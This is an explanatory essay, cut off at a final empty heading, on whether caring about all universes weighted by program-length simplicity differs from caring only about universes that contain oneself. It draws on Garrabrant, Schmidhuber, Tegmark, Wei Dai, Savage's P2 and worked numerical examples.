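# Caring about all universes weighted by simplicity, or only about those that contain oneself

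## What are the two kinds of concern?

Most work in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, assumes that an agent cares only about the world it lives in and is unsure what that world is like. A few philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have instead worked with the view that every possible universe matters, and that simpler ones matter more. A universe here is a complete possible history, and it is simple if a short computer program could produce it.

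An agent that cares about universes in proportion to their simplicity may care about all of them (unrestricted concern) or only about those that contain the agent itself (restricted concern). In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant remarked, in a comment under one of his own blog posts, that he could see no difference between the two. Unrestricted concern does sound much more extravagant, since it includes worlds that the agent will never see or touch.

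### Universes as programs

To say how simple a universe is, we first have to write it down. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) assumes that time moves in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the state of a universe at each step. The universe's whole history is then a string of symbols, with the states listed in order and separated by commas, which a program can print. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer when given the right instructions. Marcus Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) writes this as u = UTM(q), where q is the program, a finite string of zeros and ones, and u is the universe that the machine prints when it runs q.

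Many different programs can print the same universe. The usual measure of a universe's complexity is K(u), the length in bits of the shortest such program. This length has little to do with the universe's size. The physicist Max Tegmark (2007) illustrates this with whole numbers in *The Mathematical Universe*. A typical large number n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, but a very short program can list all the whole numbers. Similarly, a universe with an enormous number of inhabitants may have a very short program if its laws and starting state are simple.

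Few histories are like that. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n−20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has such a program. This is a binary version of Schmidhuber's count, from which he concluded that almost all universes are irregular, with no description much shorter than a full record of what happens in them.

The simplicity weight of a universe u is 2^(−K(u)), where K(u) is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. If three universes have shortest programs of 10, 12 and 20 bits, their weights are 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/1,048,576. The 10-bit universe counts four times as much as the 12-bit one and 1,024 times as much as the 20-bit one.

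The halving comes from coin tossing. If a coin toss sets each bit on the machine's input tape, the chance that the tape begins with one particular 10-bit program is 1/1,024. (Schmidhuber's machine also reads commas, so each further symbol divides the chance by three.) He requires programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all universes add up to at most 1. Strictly, the chance of getting a universe by coin tossing is the sum of the chances of all its programs. For finite histories, it is a theorem that this sum is at most a constant multiple of the shortest program's chance, and Schmidhuber mentions similar theorems for certain programs that never halt.

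The weights depend on the machine. Schmidhuber thought the choice of machine unimportant, because a fixed prefix, called a compiler, turns programs for one machine into programs for another, so the weights from two machines can differ only by a constant factor. But a 100-bit compiler allows a factor as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and David Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that on some contrived machine, a very short program would specify the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. There is also no general way to calculate the weights, since no algorithm finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. To compare the two kinds of concern, it is enough to use one reasonable machine for both.

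### Every mathematical universe

None of this requires the universes to exist, since an agent might treat them as possibilities, only one of which is real. Tegmark made a stronger claim, the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, which holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure. He argued that if there is an external reality independent of human beings, a complete description of it must not use human concepts such as "particle" or "observation". That description would contain only abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what mathematicians mean by a structure.

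Tegmark then asks, following the physicist John Wheeler, why our universe has these equations and not others. He answers that every mathematical structure exists physically, just as ours does, so there is no selection to explain. He calls this "mathematical democracy". These structures make up Level IV, the top level of his hierarchy of parallel universes. The lower levels contain regions of space too distant to see, regions with other physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics. Level IV adds universes with entirely different laws.

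Not every mathematical structure can be produced by a program. Tegmark suggested that only computable structures exist, meaning those whose relations can each be determined by a computation that is guaranteed to finish. This differs from Schmidhuber's assumption that a program produces the history step by step. The simplicity weights defined above apply only to universes that a program can print.

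The collection of universes may also come with a measure, a built-in fact about how real each universe is. Physicists want one because, if everything happens somewhere, they need some way to say what an observer should expect to see next. Tegmark concedes that nobody has solved this problem even for the lower levels of his hierarchy. The blogger Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, a reply to Garrabrant, calls the measure "magical reality fluid" and doubts that it exists. Without a measure, every possible experience occurs and none occurs more than another. Somewhere a person with exactly your memories is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky, and no fact about the collection makes that person less real than one who is about to see nothing unusual.

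Someone who rejects the measure can still use the weights to describe what matters to the agent. Wei Dai described this option in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), listing "how real" a world is and "how much I care" about it as two possible meanings of the same numbers. The blog post *PSA* describes a slow debate between the two camps over about two decades. It puts Tegmark and Schmidhuber on the side of an objective measure, and Dai and Garrabrant on the side of caring.

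### Expected utility and policies

The standard way to make a decision is to maximize expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of what would happen in each possible world by that world's weight, then adds up the results. It chooses the option with the highest total. In textbooks the weights are probabilities, but Dai observes that they only multiply values, so the arithmetic is the same if they express how much the agent cares about each world.

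The options can be single acts, but in this literature they are usually policies, which are rules specifying what the agent does in each situation it might face. Benya describes the procedure as making a plan for any circumstance one might end up in, and choosing the plan that does best by the weights one started with. This is the core of Dai's updateless decision theory. "Updateless" means that the agent keeps all universes in the calculation even after it observes something; the plan already specifies what to do after each observation.

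Suppose a farmer appears in two universes, one with a 10-bit program and weight 1/1,024, the other with a 12-bit program and weight 1/4,096. In the 10-bit universe, sowing all the grain now is worth 8 and storing it is worth 5. In the 12-bit universe, a drought is coming, so sowing is worth 0 and storing is worth 10. If the two universes look alike to the farmer, any policy has to prescribe the same act in both. Sowing scores 8/1,024, which is 32/4,096. Storing scores 5/1,024 + 10/4,096, which is 30/4,096. Sowing therefore scores slightly higher, but if the two universes counted equally, storing would score higher, by 15 to 8.

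Now suppose a warning, such as a red sunset, comes before the drought. The farmer can then adopt a third policy of storing after a red sunset and sowing otherwise. This policy scores 8/1,024 + 10/4,096, or 42/4,096, which is higher than either of the other two. The farmer can work this out before seeing any sunset.

### A world that nobody will run

Garrabrant's post "Preferences without Existence" is a dialogue between two speakers, A and B. In the introduction, he says he believes in a multiverse at least as large as Tegmark's and thinks it has no measure. He wants either to share this belief or, more likely, to find out why it is completely wrong.

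Speaker A describes a world inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are live or dead and change at each step according to how many of their neighbours are live. In the story, which Garrabrant notes isn't true, a solid square of live cells, 2,791 on a side, gives rise to creatures with language and a civilisation. At about step 1.6 quadrillion, one of them has worked out how to build a doomsday device, and others are trying to stop him. B hopes they succeed. The square has nearly 7.8 million cells, but its description is short because, beyond the rules of the game, a program needs little more than the number 2,791, which takes 12 binary digits.

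A then removes the usual reasons for caring, one at a time. First A supposes that the simulation has become secret, so B will never learn how it ends. B still hopes the creatures survive. Then A supposes that the operators have cancelled the project and nobody is running the simulation. B's hope doesn't change, because B cares about what follows from the rules and the starting position, whether or not any machine works it out. Tegmark came close to this view in 2007, when he asked whether a simulated universe exists "more" once someone runs it. He noted that a memory stick could probably hold a complete description of a universe like ours, and thought it absurd that the stick should affect whether the universe is real.

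B's concern changes only when A says that the world is actually an automaton similar to the Game of Life but with very complicated rules, which take millions of bits to describe. B still hopes the creatures survive, "but not nearly as much". If B applies the simplicity weight strictly, this understates the change, because one million extra bits divide the weight by a number with more than 300,000 digits. Benya, who shares the preference for simple worlds, objects to how steeply the weight falls, as the title of the reply indicates.

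B cares more about simple universes, but does not think that they exist more or are more likely to be real. A objects that B cannot decide anything without such a belief, and B answers that caring more about simple universes leads to the same decisions as the belief would. B adds that this doesn't require focusing on simple cellular automata, because it is much easier for B to change our world than the Game of Life world.

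### The comment that states the equivalence

In a comment on the post, cousin_it asked where such preferences could have come from. If evolution gave humans a scheme for caring about all possible worlds by simplicity, did our monkey, fish or bacterial ancestors already have it? Garrabrant replied that in worlds where thinking in terms of simplicity works, evolution produces minds that think that way. He said that even bacteria work on the assumption that chemistry will stay the same.

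This did not satisfy cousin_it, who answered that bacteria have adapted to their actual environment, not to a mixture of all possible environments. Evolution can be seen as a learning process that starts from some initial weighting of possibilities and revises it as evidence comes in. Even if the initial weighting favoured simplicity, there would be no reason for evolution to produce a mind that returned to that weighting and ignored everything learned since. A mind that started from the revised weighting would probably be far more efficient.

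Garrabrant asked in return whether the complaint would still apply if he instead said he cared only about the universes that contain him, again weighted by simplicity. At the time, he saw "no difference" between this and caring about all universes, because his actions do "not change the universes that do not contain me". When cousin_it pointed out that B, in the dialogue, compares two universes that B isn't in, Garrabrant did not withdraw those preferences, but said they carry no evolutionary disadvantage because his decision procedure is independent of them.

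In symbols, let w(u) be the simplicity weight of universe u, and let V(u, π) be the value, to the agent, of the history that u would have if the agent followed policy π. Unrestricted concern gives each policy the score

All(π) = Σ w(u) × V(u, π), summed over every universe u,

and restricted concern gives it the score

Mine(π) = Σ w(u) × V(u, π), summed over only those universes u that contain the agent.

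The weights sum to at most 1, so both scores are finite as long as there is some limit to how good or bad a history can be. The two scores usually differ, but Garrabrant claimed that the same policies are best under both All and Mine, because the terms that appear only in All stay the same whatever the agent does.

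## Why would ignoring universes without me leave my choices unchanged?

The proof takes only a few lines. Sort the universes into those that contain the agent and those that do not, and add up each group separately:

All(π) = Mine(π) + Rest(π),

where Rest(π) is the sum of w(u) × V(u, π) over the universes without the agent. Suppose Rest(π) comes to the same finite number R whichever policy the agent follows. Then for any two policies π and ρ,

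All(π) − All(ρ) = (Mine(π) + R) − (Mine(ρ) + R) = Mine(π) − Mine(ρ).

If π beats ρ on one score, it beats ρ by the same margin on the other, so the two scores rank all policies in the same order. This also holds for an agent that picks its policy by coin toss, because the expected value of All is still the expected value of Mine plus R.

An agent that cares only about universes that contain it may want their weights to add up to 1, as probabilities do. Those weights add up to some number W, usually less than 1, so the agent can divide each weight by W. This also divides every policy's score by W. As long as at least one universe contains the agent, W is positive, so the policies stay in the same order.

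### An example with three universes

Suppose there are only three universes, A, B and C, and the agent has to choose between options x and y.

| Universe | Weight | Contains the agent? | Value under x | Value under y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | yes | 10 | 6 |
| B | 1/4 | yes | 0 | 12 |
| C | 1/4 | no | 100 | 100 |

Option y scores higher than x in all three calculations. With unrestricted concern, x scores 5 + 0 + 25 = 30 and y scores 3 + 3 + 25 = 31. With restricted concern, the 25 points from C disappear, leaving 5 for x and 6 for y. If the agent rescales the weights of A and B to 2/3 and 1/3, the scores become about 6.7 for x and 8 for y.

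C makes up more than four fifths of both unrestricted totals but does not affect the choice. Even if a catastrophe made C worth minus one million under both options, the totals would be −249,995 and −249,994, and y would still be ahead by 1.

Suppose that choosing y lowered the value of C from 100 to 90. The unrestricted total for y would then fall to 28.5, so an agent with unrestricted concern would choose x, while an agent with restricted concern would still choose y. If C dropped by less than 4 points, y would stay ahead on both scores. So the two agents can agree even when Rest(π) varies a little, but the proof no longer guarantees that they will.

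### What the proof assumes

The proof needs Garrabrant's condition, the second in this list, and three others.

1. Value adds up across universes. The value of the whole collection is the weighted sum of the values of its members, so events in C cannot change how much a good outcome in A counts.
2. The agent's policy does not affect the excluded universes. This could fail if one of them contains somebody who predicts what the agent will do, or who reasons in the same way.
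3. Which universes contain the agent does not depend on its policy. The proof sorts the universes once, before comparing any policies, and the sorting would change if a policy could prevent the agent from ever existing.
4. The excluded sum is finite. If R were infinite, the unrestricted scores would be infinite too, and subtracting one from the other would give no answer.

Later sections test these conditions. Simplicity is not among them, since the algebra works for any weights whatever.

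### Savage's version of the cancelling step

Decision theorists knew the step in which R cancels long before anyone applied it to a multiverse. It follows from P2, the second postulate in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, which *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (Liu, 2017) sets out formally. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and an event is a set of states. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event E, the agent's preference between them depends only on their consequences inside E, so replacing the shared consequences with different shared ones doesn't change the preference.

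Let the states be the universes A, B and C, and let E be the set containing A and B. Options x and y agree outside E, because both give 100 in C. An agent that satisfies P2 and prefers y must still prefer y if both options instead give 0 in C, or minus one million. This version of the argument uses no weights or sums, so the agent does not have to maximize expected utility.

Savage also used P2 to define conditional preference. An agent prefers one act to another given E if it prefers that act after both are changed to match outside E. Restricted concern is preference given E, where E is the set of universes that contain the agent. Liu explains that Savage did not want to start from conditional preferences because that would have required undefined terms for knowledge and possibility. On Savage's definition, the restricted ranking follows from the unrestricted one, and the agent never has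 to learn or suppose that it is in A or B.

Savage motivated P2 with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying property shortly before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage thought that people accept this reasoning, the sure-thing principle, more readily than any other principle of decision outside logic.

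P2 is stronger than the informal principle, however. Liu proves that P2 implies the principle, then gives an example of preferences that satisfy the principle but violate P2, in which the agent wants things to turn out the same way inside E as outside it. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, call P2 a "separability" postulate. The first condition provides this separability, since it lets the agent judge what happens in A and B without looking at C. People who are sensitive to ambiguity do not choose like this, because they treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that such preferences must lack one of two properties that expected utility combines: roughly, ignoring the possibilities one has excluded, and keeping to the plan one made before excluding them.

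### Same choices, different preferences

Suppose C is the Game of Life world from Garrabrant's dialogue, where some creatures are trying to stop a doomsday device. Both agents choose y. The agent that cares about all universes also hopes the creatures succeed, while the other is indifferent.

If both agents could change C, they would act differently. Suppose a button raises the value of C from 100 to 120 but lowers the value of A by 4. The agent with unrestricted concern counts a gain of 20 × 1/4 = 5 and a loss of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so it presses the button. The agent with restricted concern counts only the loss of 2, so it does not. The proof does not apply here because the button violates the second condition.

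No such button could exist if C is beyond the agent's influence. The history of C follows from its program as the digits of π follow from the definition of π, and nothing that happens in A or B can alter it. Someone who thinks preferences are only patterns in the choices people actually face would say that a wish no available choice can express is not a preference. On that view, Garrabrant was right to see "no difference" between the two kinds of concern.

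That view is too narrow even for Savage's theory. Savage counts every assignment of consequences to states as an act, though nobody could carry out most of them. For example, one act gives 10 in A, 0 in B and 100 in C, and another gives 10, 0 and 120. The agent must rank these two even though nobody will ever offer the choice. An agent with unrestricted concern prefers the second, while an agent with restricted concern is indifferent.

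In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi relies on the same kind of unavailable choice. He believes that basically everything can be put as a bet, but he thinks money is a poor stake because ten dollars are worth little during hyperinflation. The best stake he can think of is a new happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. Nobody can pay out such a bet, but we can still ask in which circumstances a person would prefer the planet to appear. If it would appear in C, an agent with unrestricted concern wants it and the other agent is indifferent. Matolcsi concedes that the method fails when it is unclear where the planet would be, for example when the question is whether we live in a simulation. This is not a problem for C, because its program specifies it completely.

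A more everyday argument comes from a mailing-list discussion, *relevance of the real measure*, in which Dai (2001) points out that people write wills and set up foundations although they will never see the effects. But a will does have effects, so the example shows only that people care about things they will never observe. Hopes about the past are a closer match, because nobody can change the past. Someone who reads about an old shipwreck may hope that the passengers died quickly, and it would be odd to deny that this person prefers a history in which they did.

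So the two agents do have different preferences. Garrabrant implied this when he kept his preferences about universes without him while granting that they don't affect his decisions.

In such cases, an agent's choices give no evidence of how much it cares about C. One comment under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* proposes a test for how much people care about different worlds. If a watertight argument convinced you that every possible world is real, would you spend all your money on lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds in which you win? If not, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. But a lottery ticket can only win in a world that contains the buyer, so the test can't show how much someone cares about C. An agent could weight C a million times more heavily than A, or hope that everyone in C suffers, and still choose y.

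This makes it hard to answer a suspicion that kokotajlod raised in a comment on Benya's post. He suspected that people who claim to value simple universes might only wish they did, for the sake of an elegant theory, and he objected that one can rescue almost any theory by choosing one's values to suit it. Garrabrant answered that simplicity weights were the closest he could get to counting all universes equally. Nothing Garrabrant does could show which of the two is right about how he values universes that don't contain him.

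### Could evolution have produced such preferences?

The proof supports Garrabrant's reply to cousin_it that such preferences carry no evolutionary disadvantage. Natural selection depends on what organisms do, and two organisms that follow the same policy in the same surroundings will leave the same number of descendants on average.

The reply assumes that holding a preference uses no resources. A brain that uses energy to work out the fate of other universes has less left for finding food, and to that extent cousin_it's point about efficiency still stands. The energy used is probably tiny if people consult the preference only when they read philosophy.

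More seriously, the reply does not explain where the preferences came from. If selection cannot remove them because they never alter behaviour, it cannot have favoured them either, or adjusted them so that concern halves with each extra bit in a universe's program. As far as selection goes, we could equally have ended up caring more about complicated universes.

Preferences about universes without oneself could be a by-product of a useful habit. In a comment on Benya's post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that evolution eliminated "anti-inductive" ways of forming expectations, such as being sure that something will happen because it never has before. The surviving minds expect simple patterns to continue. They might then carry this habit over to universes where it is no use to them, and nothing would correct it. Nesov himself discusses only events in a mind's own model of the world, so extending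 his idea to other universes is a guess. He also admits that his reasoning is circular. Simple worlds with natural selection could have produced minds like ours, but so could weird worlds with magic, and he picks the first explanation because his own mind favours simplicity.

Dai had found a similar problem in 2001, in an exchange with Hal Finney on the same mailing list. Finney imagined someone who faces a 90% chance of outcome A and a 10% chance of outcome B, but cares only about what happens if B occurs and bets accordingly. Dai agreed that in a single universe, such people would not survive for long. But if both outcomes occur, each in its own universe, they do very well in the B universe, the only one they care about, and everybody else does badly there. To say that evolution has mostly eliminated them, one must already have decided that the A universe counts for more. Finney answered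 that each of us is more likely to find ourselves in a universe with a high measure, because that is what measure means. Dai replied that measure has no bearing on an agent's decisions unless the agent's values include it.

Finney's gambler acts on his odd preference, so selection can work against him in the A universe. But a preference about universes that do not contain the agent does not affect what the agent does, so selection cannot favor or disfavor it in any universe.

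*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers whether our genes might supply the weights. Dai objects that we would then have to explain the weighting that evolution itself started from.

In a comment under Benya's post, he offered another explanation, which doesn't rely on selection. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so it cannot distribute its care over all universes in a way that differs too much from some simplicity weighting. To care especially about one very complicated universe, it would have to store a description of that universe. A theorem supports this. If a program of k bits can compute a weighting, and the weights add up to at most 1, then the weighting gives each universe at most about 2ᵏ times its simplicity weight.

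This limit is very loose. If it takes 1,000 bits to write down what someone cares about, the factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, and a brain stores far more than 1,000 bits. Dai thought that simplicity weights might seem reasonable to us and still be the wrong values, and that it was just as plausible that we do, or should, distribute our care some other way.

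## Does simplicity still matter among the universes that contain me?

The cancelling proof works for any weights, so it gives an agent no reason to count simple universes more than complicated ones. Such a preference might seem unnecessary if the agent cares only about universes that contain it, because that seems to leave only its own world, which it can learn about by observation.

However much an agent observes, infinitely many universes contain an agent with exactly the same past, and some of them differ only in what happens tomorrow. Matolcsi's example in *Probabilities are not the right concept* is a law of nature under which the sun rises every day until June 1, 2026, and never again. Before that date, this law fits every recorded sunrise as well as the ordinary law does. On May 31, an agent that cares only about universes containing itself still has to decide how much universes with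 each law should count.

### Pumpkins tomorrow

Two universes could have the same history up to tonight. In the lawful universe, tomorrow is an ordinary day. In the pumpkin universe, which borrows Benya's example, purple pumpkins fall from the sky tomorrow morning. The pumpkin universe's program is 20 bits longer because it has to describe the exception, so the lawful universe counts 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times as much.

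Suppose staying indoors tomorrow means a loss of 1 for the agent, while going out under falling pumpkins means a loss of 1,000. The two universes look alike tonight, so any policy prescribes the same act in both. If we give the lawful universe a weight of 1 and the pumpkin universe a weight of 1/1,048,576, staying in has a weighted loss of just over 1. Going out has a weighted loss of about 0.001, all of it from the pumpkin universe. Staying in is therefore about a thousand times worse. It would be better only if the pumpkins did more than about a million units of damage, or if the exception took nine bits or fewer to describe.

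If the two universes counted equally, going out would mean a loss of 1,000 and staying in a loss of 2, so the agent would stay in. But it would also have to consider a universe with the same past in which pumpkins crash through the roof and hurt only people who stay indoors. For any ordinary act, there is a universe in which it leads to disaster tomorrow and another in which it is the only way to avoid disaster. With equal weights, these possibilities cancel out, and the agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

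If all n-bit histories count equally, then for any opening, exactly half of the histories that share it continue with a 0 and half with a 1. This is true even if the opening is a million zeros, so the earlier bits give no evidence about the next one. With simplicity weights, a program that prints zeros forever gets more weight than one that prints a million zeros and then a 1, because the second program has to specify when the zeros stop.

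Twenty bits is too few for a realistic exception. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 5 trillion days. Picking out one typical day from 5 trillion takes about 42 bits, and describing the pumpkins takes more. Endless other things might go wrong tomorrow, but even their combined weight is small. Because programs are self-delimiting, all the programs that share an opening together weigh no more than that opening. If the programs for these strange universes state the laws, then the date, then what happens, all of tomorrow's possible oddities together weigh roughly 4 trillion times less than the lawful universe.

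The agent can use the weights to decide what to do, but not to work out which universe it is in. In Benya's example, physicists discover a very simple program for the laws of nature. In another universe with the same laws, somebody intervened long ago so that orchids never evolved. The people there run the same experiments, find the same laws and wrongly conclude that the simple program produced their universe, when it actually produces one with orchids. We might be making the same mistake if the simple program produces a world without orchids and ours needed an intervention.

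Benya accepts that, before we consider what we care about, we probably live in a complicated universe of this kind, but argues that we should act as if our universe is simple. If everyone in our position does so, the people who do live in the simple universe will be right, and their universe counts most.

### What the weight could mean

Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four things the weights could measure and finds a difficulty with each.

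| Which worlds are real? | What does the weight measure? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky |
| All of them | Belief about which world I am in | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world, but the weights cannot all be equal |
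| All of them, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about what determines them |
| All of them | How much I care about each world | The choice seems arbitrary, or else it is one more unsolved problem about values |

The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

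Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem with all four. The weights an agent starts with should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, one could infer from the simplicity weights which universal Turing machine was used by whoever chose them. He leans towards caring because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

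Dai began the 2001 exchange about a gambler who cares only about outcome B by asking why a "real" measure should matter to someone who ignores it. In his version, universe A has measure 0.9, universe B has measure 0.1, and you can bet $10 at even odds on what happens in A. The expected gain is $8, but if you care only about B, you refuse. Dai thought refusing could be rational even if A had measure 1 and B had measure 0, because B would still exist in some platonic sense. Caring only about the universes that contain you does not settle whether refusing is rational, since you are in both.

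Finney thought that measure determines what we are likely to experience, and gave the example of two inhabited worlds simulated on a computer. He said that writing 0.9 beside one would not make it more real, but running it nine times as often as the other might plausibly make its inhabitants more likely to experience that world. Dai answered that nobody inside the simulations would notice the difference, and that it still wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about the world that ran more often. He added that without a decision theory, a prediction is also just a number attached to a statement.

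We could not settle this disagreement by watching what people choose, because a policy's score depends only on the product of weight and value. If we divide a universe's weight by a million and multiply all the values in it by a million, every policy keeps the same score. One agent might give the pumpkin universe a millionth of the lawful universe's weight and care equally about what happens in each. Another might give the two universes equal weight but care only a millionth as much about what happens in the pumpkin universe. They would always choose alike, although we would naturally say that the first has a belief about pumpkins and the second has unusual values.

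Matolcsi concludes that the word "belief" has nothing left to describe. He argues that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste if it doesn't. Being surprised means ending up in a situation one had not planned for. On this account, an agent that makes no plans for pumpkins because it cares little about the pumpkin universe already expects no pumpkins.

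Caring does not explain why the world looks so orderly. In a comment under Benya's post, FeepingCreature argued that most complicated universes also look complicated, so if they all exist, we should be very surprised to find ourselves in one that looks simple. Any theory that led us to expect this would then have an enormous advantage. Benya argues in the post that orderly experiences must also happen to somebody, so having them does not conflict with the view. That is true, but somebody watching pumpkins fall could say the same about disorderly experiences. Garrabrant rejects the question, saying that it makes no sense to call our world unlikely without a measure over universes. People who think some universes are more real than others can at least try to explain why ours looks orderly.

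### Caring about quantum branches

Physicists and philosophers have faced a smaller form of this problem, in which every world contains a version of the agent. According to the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world branches when someone makes a measurement, and each possible outcome happens in some branch. Critics often object that this interpretation cannot make sense of quantum probabilities, as Huw Price notes in *Probability in the Everett World*. If every outcome is certain to happen, it is hard to see what a 90% chance of one of them could be.

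The philosopher David Wallace describes one possible attitude he calls "objective determinism". On this view, branching leaves a person with several future descendants, and the person should act to benefit them for the same reason that people in a world without branching act to benefit their single future self. A bet that pays off in only one branch puts the descendants' interests in conflict, so the person has to decide how much priority to give each.

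Wallace had argued elsewhere that a person about to make a measurement should instead be uncertain what will happen. He and the physicist David Deutsch had tried to derive the quantum probabilities from axioms about rational choice, and Wallace thought decision theory applied only if this uncertainty was the right attitude. Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that there is no such uncertainty, but that the derivation can do without it. In her view, an agent should care about all its future branches, and the numbers in the theorem are how much it cares about each, which she calls a caring measure.

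Greaves acknowledges that her reading makes one of the axioms, Measurement Neutrality, less plausible. Roughly, this axiom requires an agent to be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity if the payoffs are the same. An agent who is merely unsure of the outcome has little reason to mind which apparatus is used, but one who cares about every branch might, because different apparatus can produce different branches.

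Greaves's proposal shows that people had reasons unrelated to simple universes for treating weights as degrees of caring. But she had support for her weights that Garrabrant lacked. Quantum theory already assigns a number to each branch, and the theorem is supposed to show that a rational agent must care about each branch in proportion to its number. There is no comparable theorem for caring about programs in proportion to 2 to the minus their length.

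### Equal care over program tapes

Garrabrant offers an argument rather than a theorem, and he denies that he favours simple universes at all. In a comment under Benya's post, he imagines each universe as an infinite string of bits. A finite part of the string encodes a machine, and the rest is random bits that the machine can read but doesn't have to. Any given 10-bit program begins one in 1,024 of these strings, and shorter programs begin a larger share. An agent that cares equally about all the strings therefore ends up with the simplicity weights, up to a constant factor.

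Garrabrant developed this idea in response to readers who thought he was unfairly biased towards people born in simple universes. In a comment on Benya's post, kokotajlod suggested that Garrabrant would once have called this bias "physics racism". The bias looks severe in the pumpkin example. If one person in the lawful universe suffers a loss of 1, and a million people in the pumpkin universe each suffer the same loss, the million losses together count for 1,000,000/1,048,576, or about 0.95, which is less than the one person's loss. Under restricted concern, the people whose losses count for so little include someone who has all of the agent's memories and is about to walk out under the pumpkins.

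Garrabrant replied that he was comparing infinite clusters of universes, not one person with a million people. Each universe in one cluster can be matched with a million in another, and the reverse is also possible, so neither cluster is larger in any absolute sense. A critic who calls his weights unfair therefore has to choose another measure of the clusters' size. He thought the uniform measure over tapes was the fairest available, and his weights follow from it.

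This reply shows that "count every universe equally" is not a clear alternative. It is weaker in the case of one person against a million, because those numbers are finite. The lawful universe becomes a large cluster only if we count each tape that produces it separately, even though they all print the same history.

Garrabrant anticipates this in his comment. Many simple machines never read the rest of their tapes, so the universes they produce are exactly alike. He shares the feeling that a million copies of one good thing are worth less than a million different good things, but he suspects that it applies only within a single universe and that we are wrong to extend it to universes that cannot communicate.

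A comment on Joe Carlsmith's *On Infinite Ethics* (2022) offers a different defence. The commenter points out that counting people requires deciding where one person ends and another begins, and suggests caring about the total simplicity of good and bad experiences instead of their number. Somebody who already finds that attractive will not think the weights unfair, but the argument gives those who do think so no reason to change their minds.

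The charge of unfairness depends on the people under the pumpkins being just as real as everyone else, so it matters much less if the weights are beliefs about which universe is the only real one. Nobody thinks it unfair to leave the umbrella at home when it almost certainly won't rain, even though anyone who got wet in the unlikely case would have wanted it.

### Choosing values to fit a theory

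In his exchange with Garrabrant under Benya's post, kokotajlod gave an example of how someone can defend a theory by choosing suitable values. Suppose somebody believes that a teapot is orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. If the universe is big enough for every physically possible thing to happen somewhere, infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot. The believer can say that those copies matter more than the others and then act as if the teapot is there, without making a mistake by his own standards.

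Garrabrant agreed that there is no objective difference between this and his own position. He compared it to morality, saying that there is also no objective reason why killing is bad, but that from his point of view killing really is bad and would still be bad if he changed his mind. He felt the same way about simple things being more important.

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, if the weights are only a matter of caring, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about the infinitely many worlds where everything turns out well. The reply was that people already care about other worlds too and want them to go better, which is also why they don't change their values to make every outcome infinitely good. The reply also denied that wishful thinking shows that people start with different weights, and attributed it instead to evolution, which built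 brains that find it rewarding to expect good things, even when the expectation comes from bad reasoning.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an agent could pick whatever weights it liked, but kokotajlod was also worried about how we judge theories. Garrabrant had said that his view "adds up to normality", meaning that it recommends the same ordinary behaviour as before. That is not much of a point in his favour if the teapot believer can reach whatever behaviour he wants by the same method.

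To show the danger, kokotajlod imagined a society divided between two simplicity weightings that disagree about the result of an experiment in a big particle collider. The result is evidence for one side if the weights are beliefs, but he argued that it has no bearing on the dispute if they express caring. The side that was wrong could say that it never made a prediction and that it lives in a more complicated world than it had hoped.

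The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Suppose an agent divides its care equally between the two weightings. Universes with the observed result have 1/1,000 of the weight under the first and 1/2 under the second. Among universes consistent with the result, 500 times as much of the agent's care therefore comes from the second weighting as from the first. After seeing the result, the agent acts almost as if the second weighting were correct, just as an undecided believer would. An agent that had put all its care on the first weighting would not change its behaviour, but neither would a believer who had been certain of it. The remaining difference is that the believer can admit to having been wrong about the world.

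kokotajlod also made a prediction about Garrabrant. He was willing to bet that if somebody proved that an objective measure exists and favours simplicity, Garrabrant would happily go back to valuing all worlds equally. If he really valued simplicity, one might expect him to apply both weights. A 20-bit difference would then count twice, and the ratio would rise from about a million to about a trillion.

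Garrabrant said he would not count simplicity twice, because each universe has only one weight and an objective measure would replace his own. This is consistent, but it partly supports kokotajlod's suspicion, since in this respect the weights are more like a stand-in for a missing fact than an ordinary value. Garrabrant would give up his weights if a real measure turned out to favour complicated worlds, but he would not give up a dislike of killing if somebody proved a theorem about physics.

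### One disorderly event

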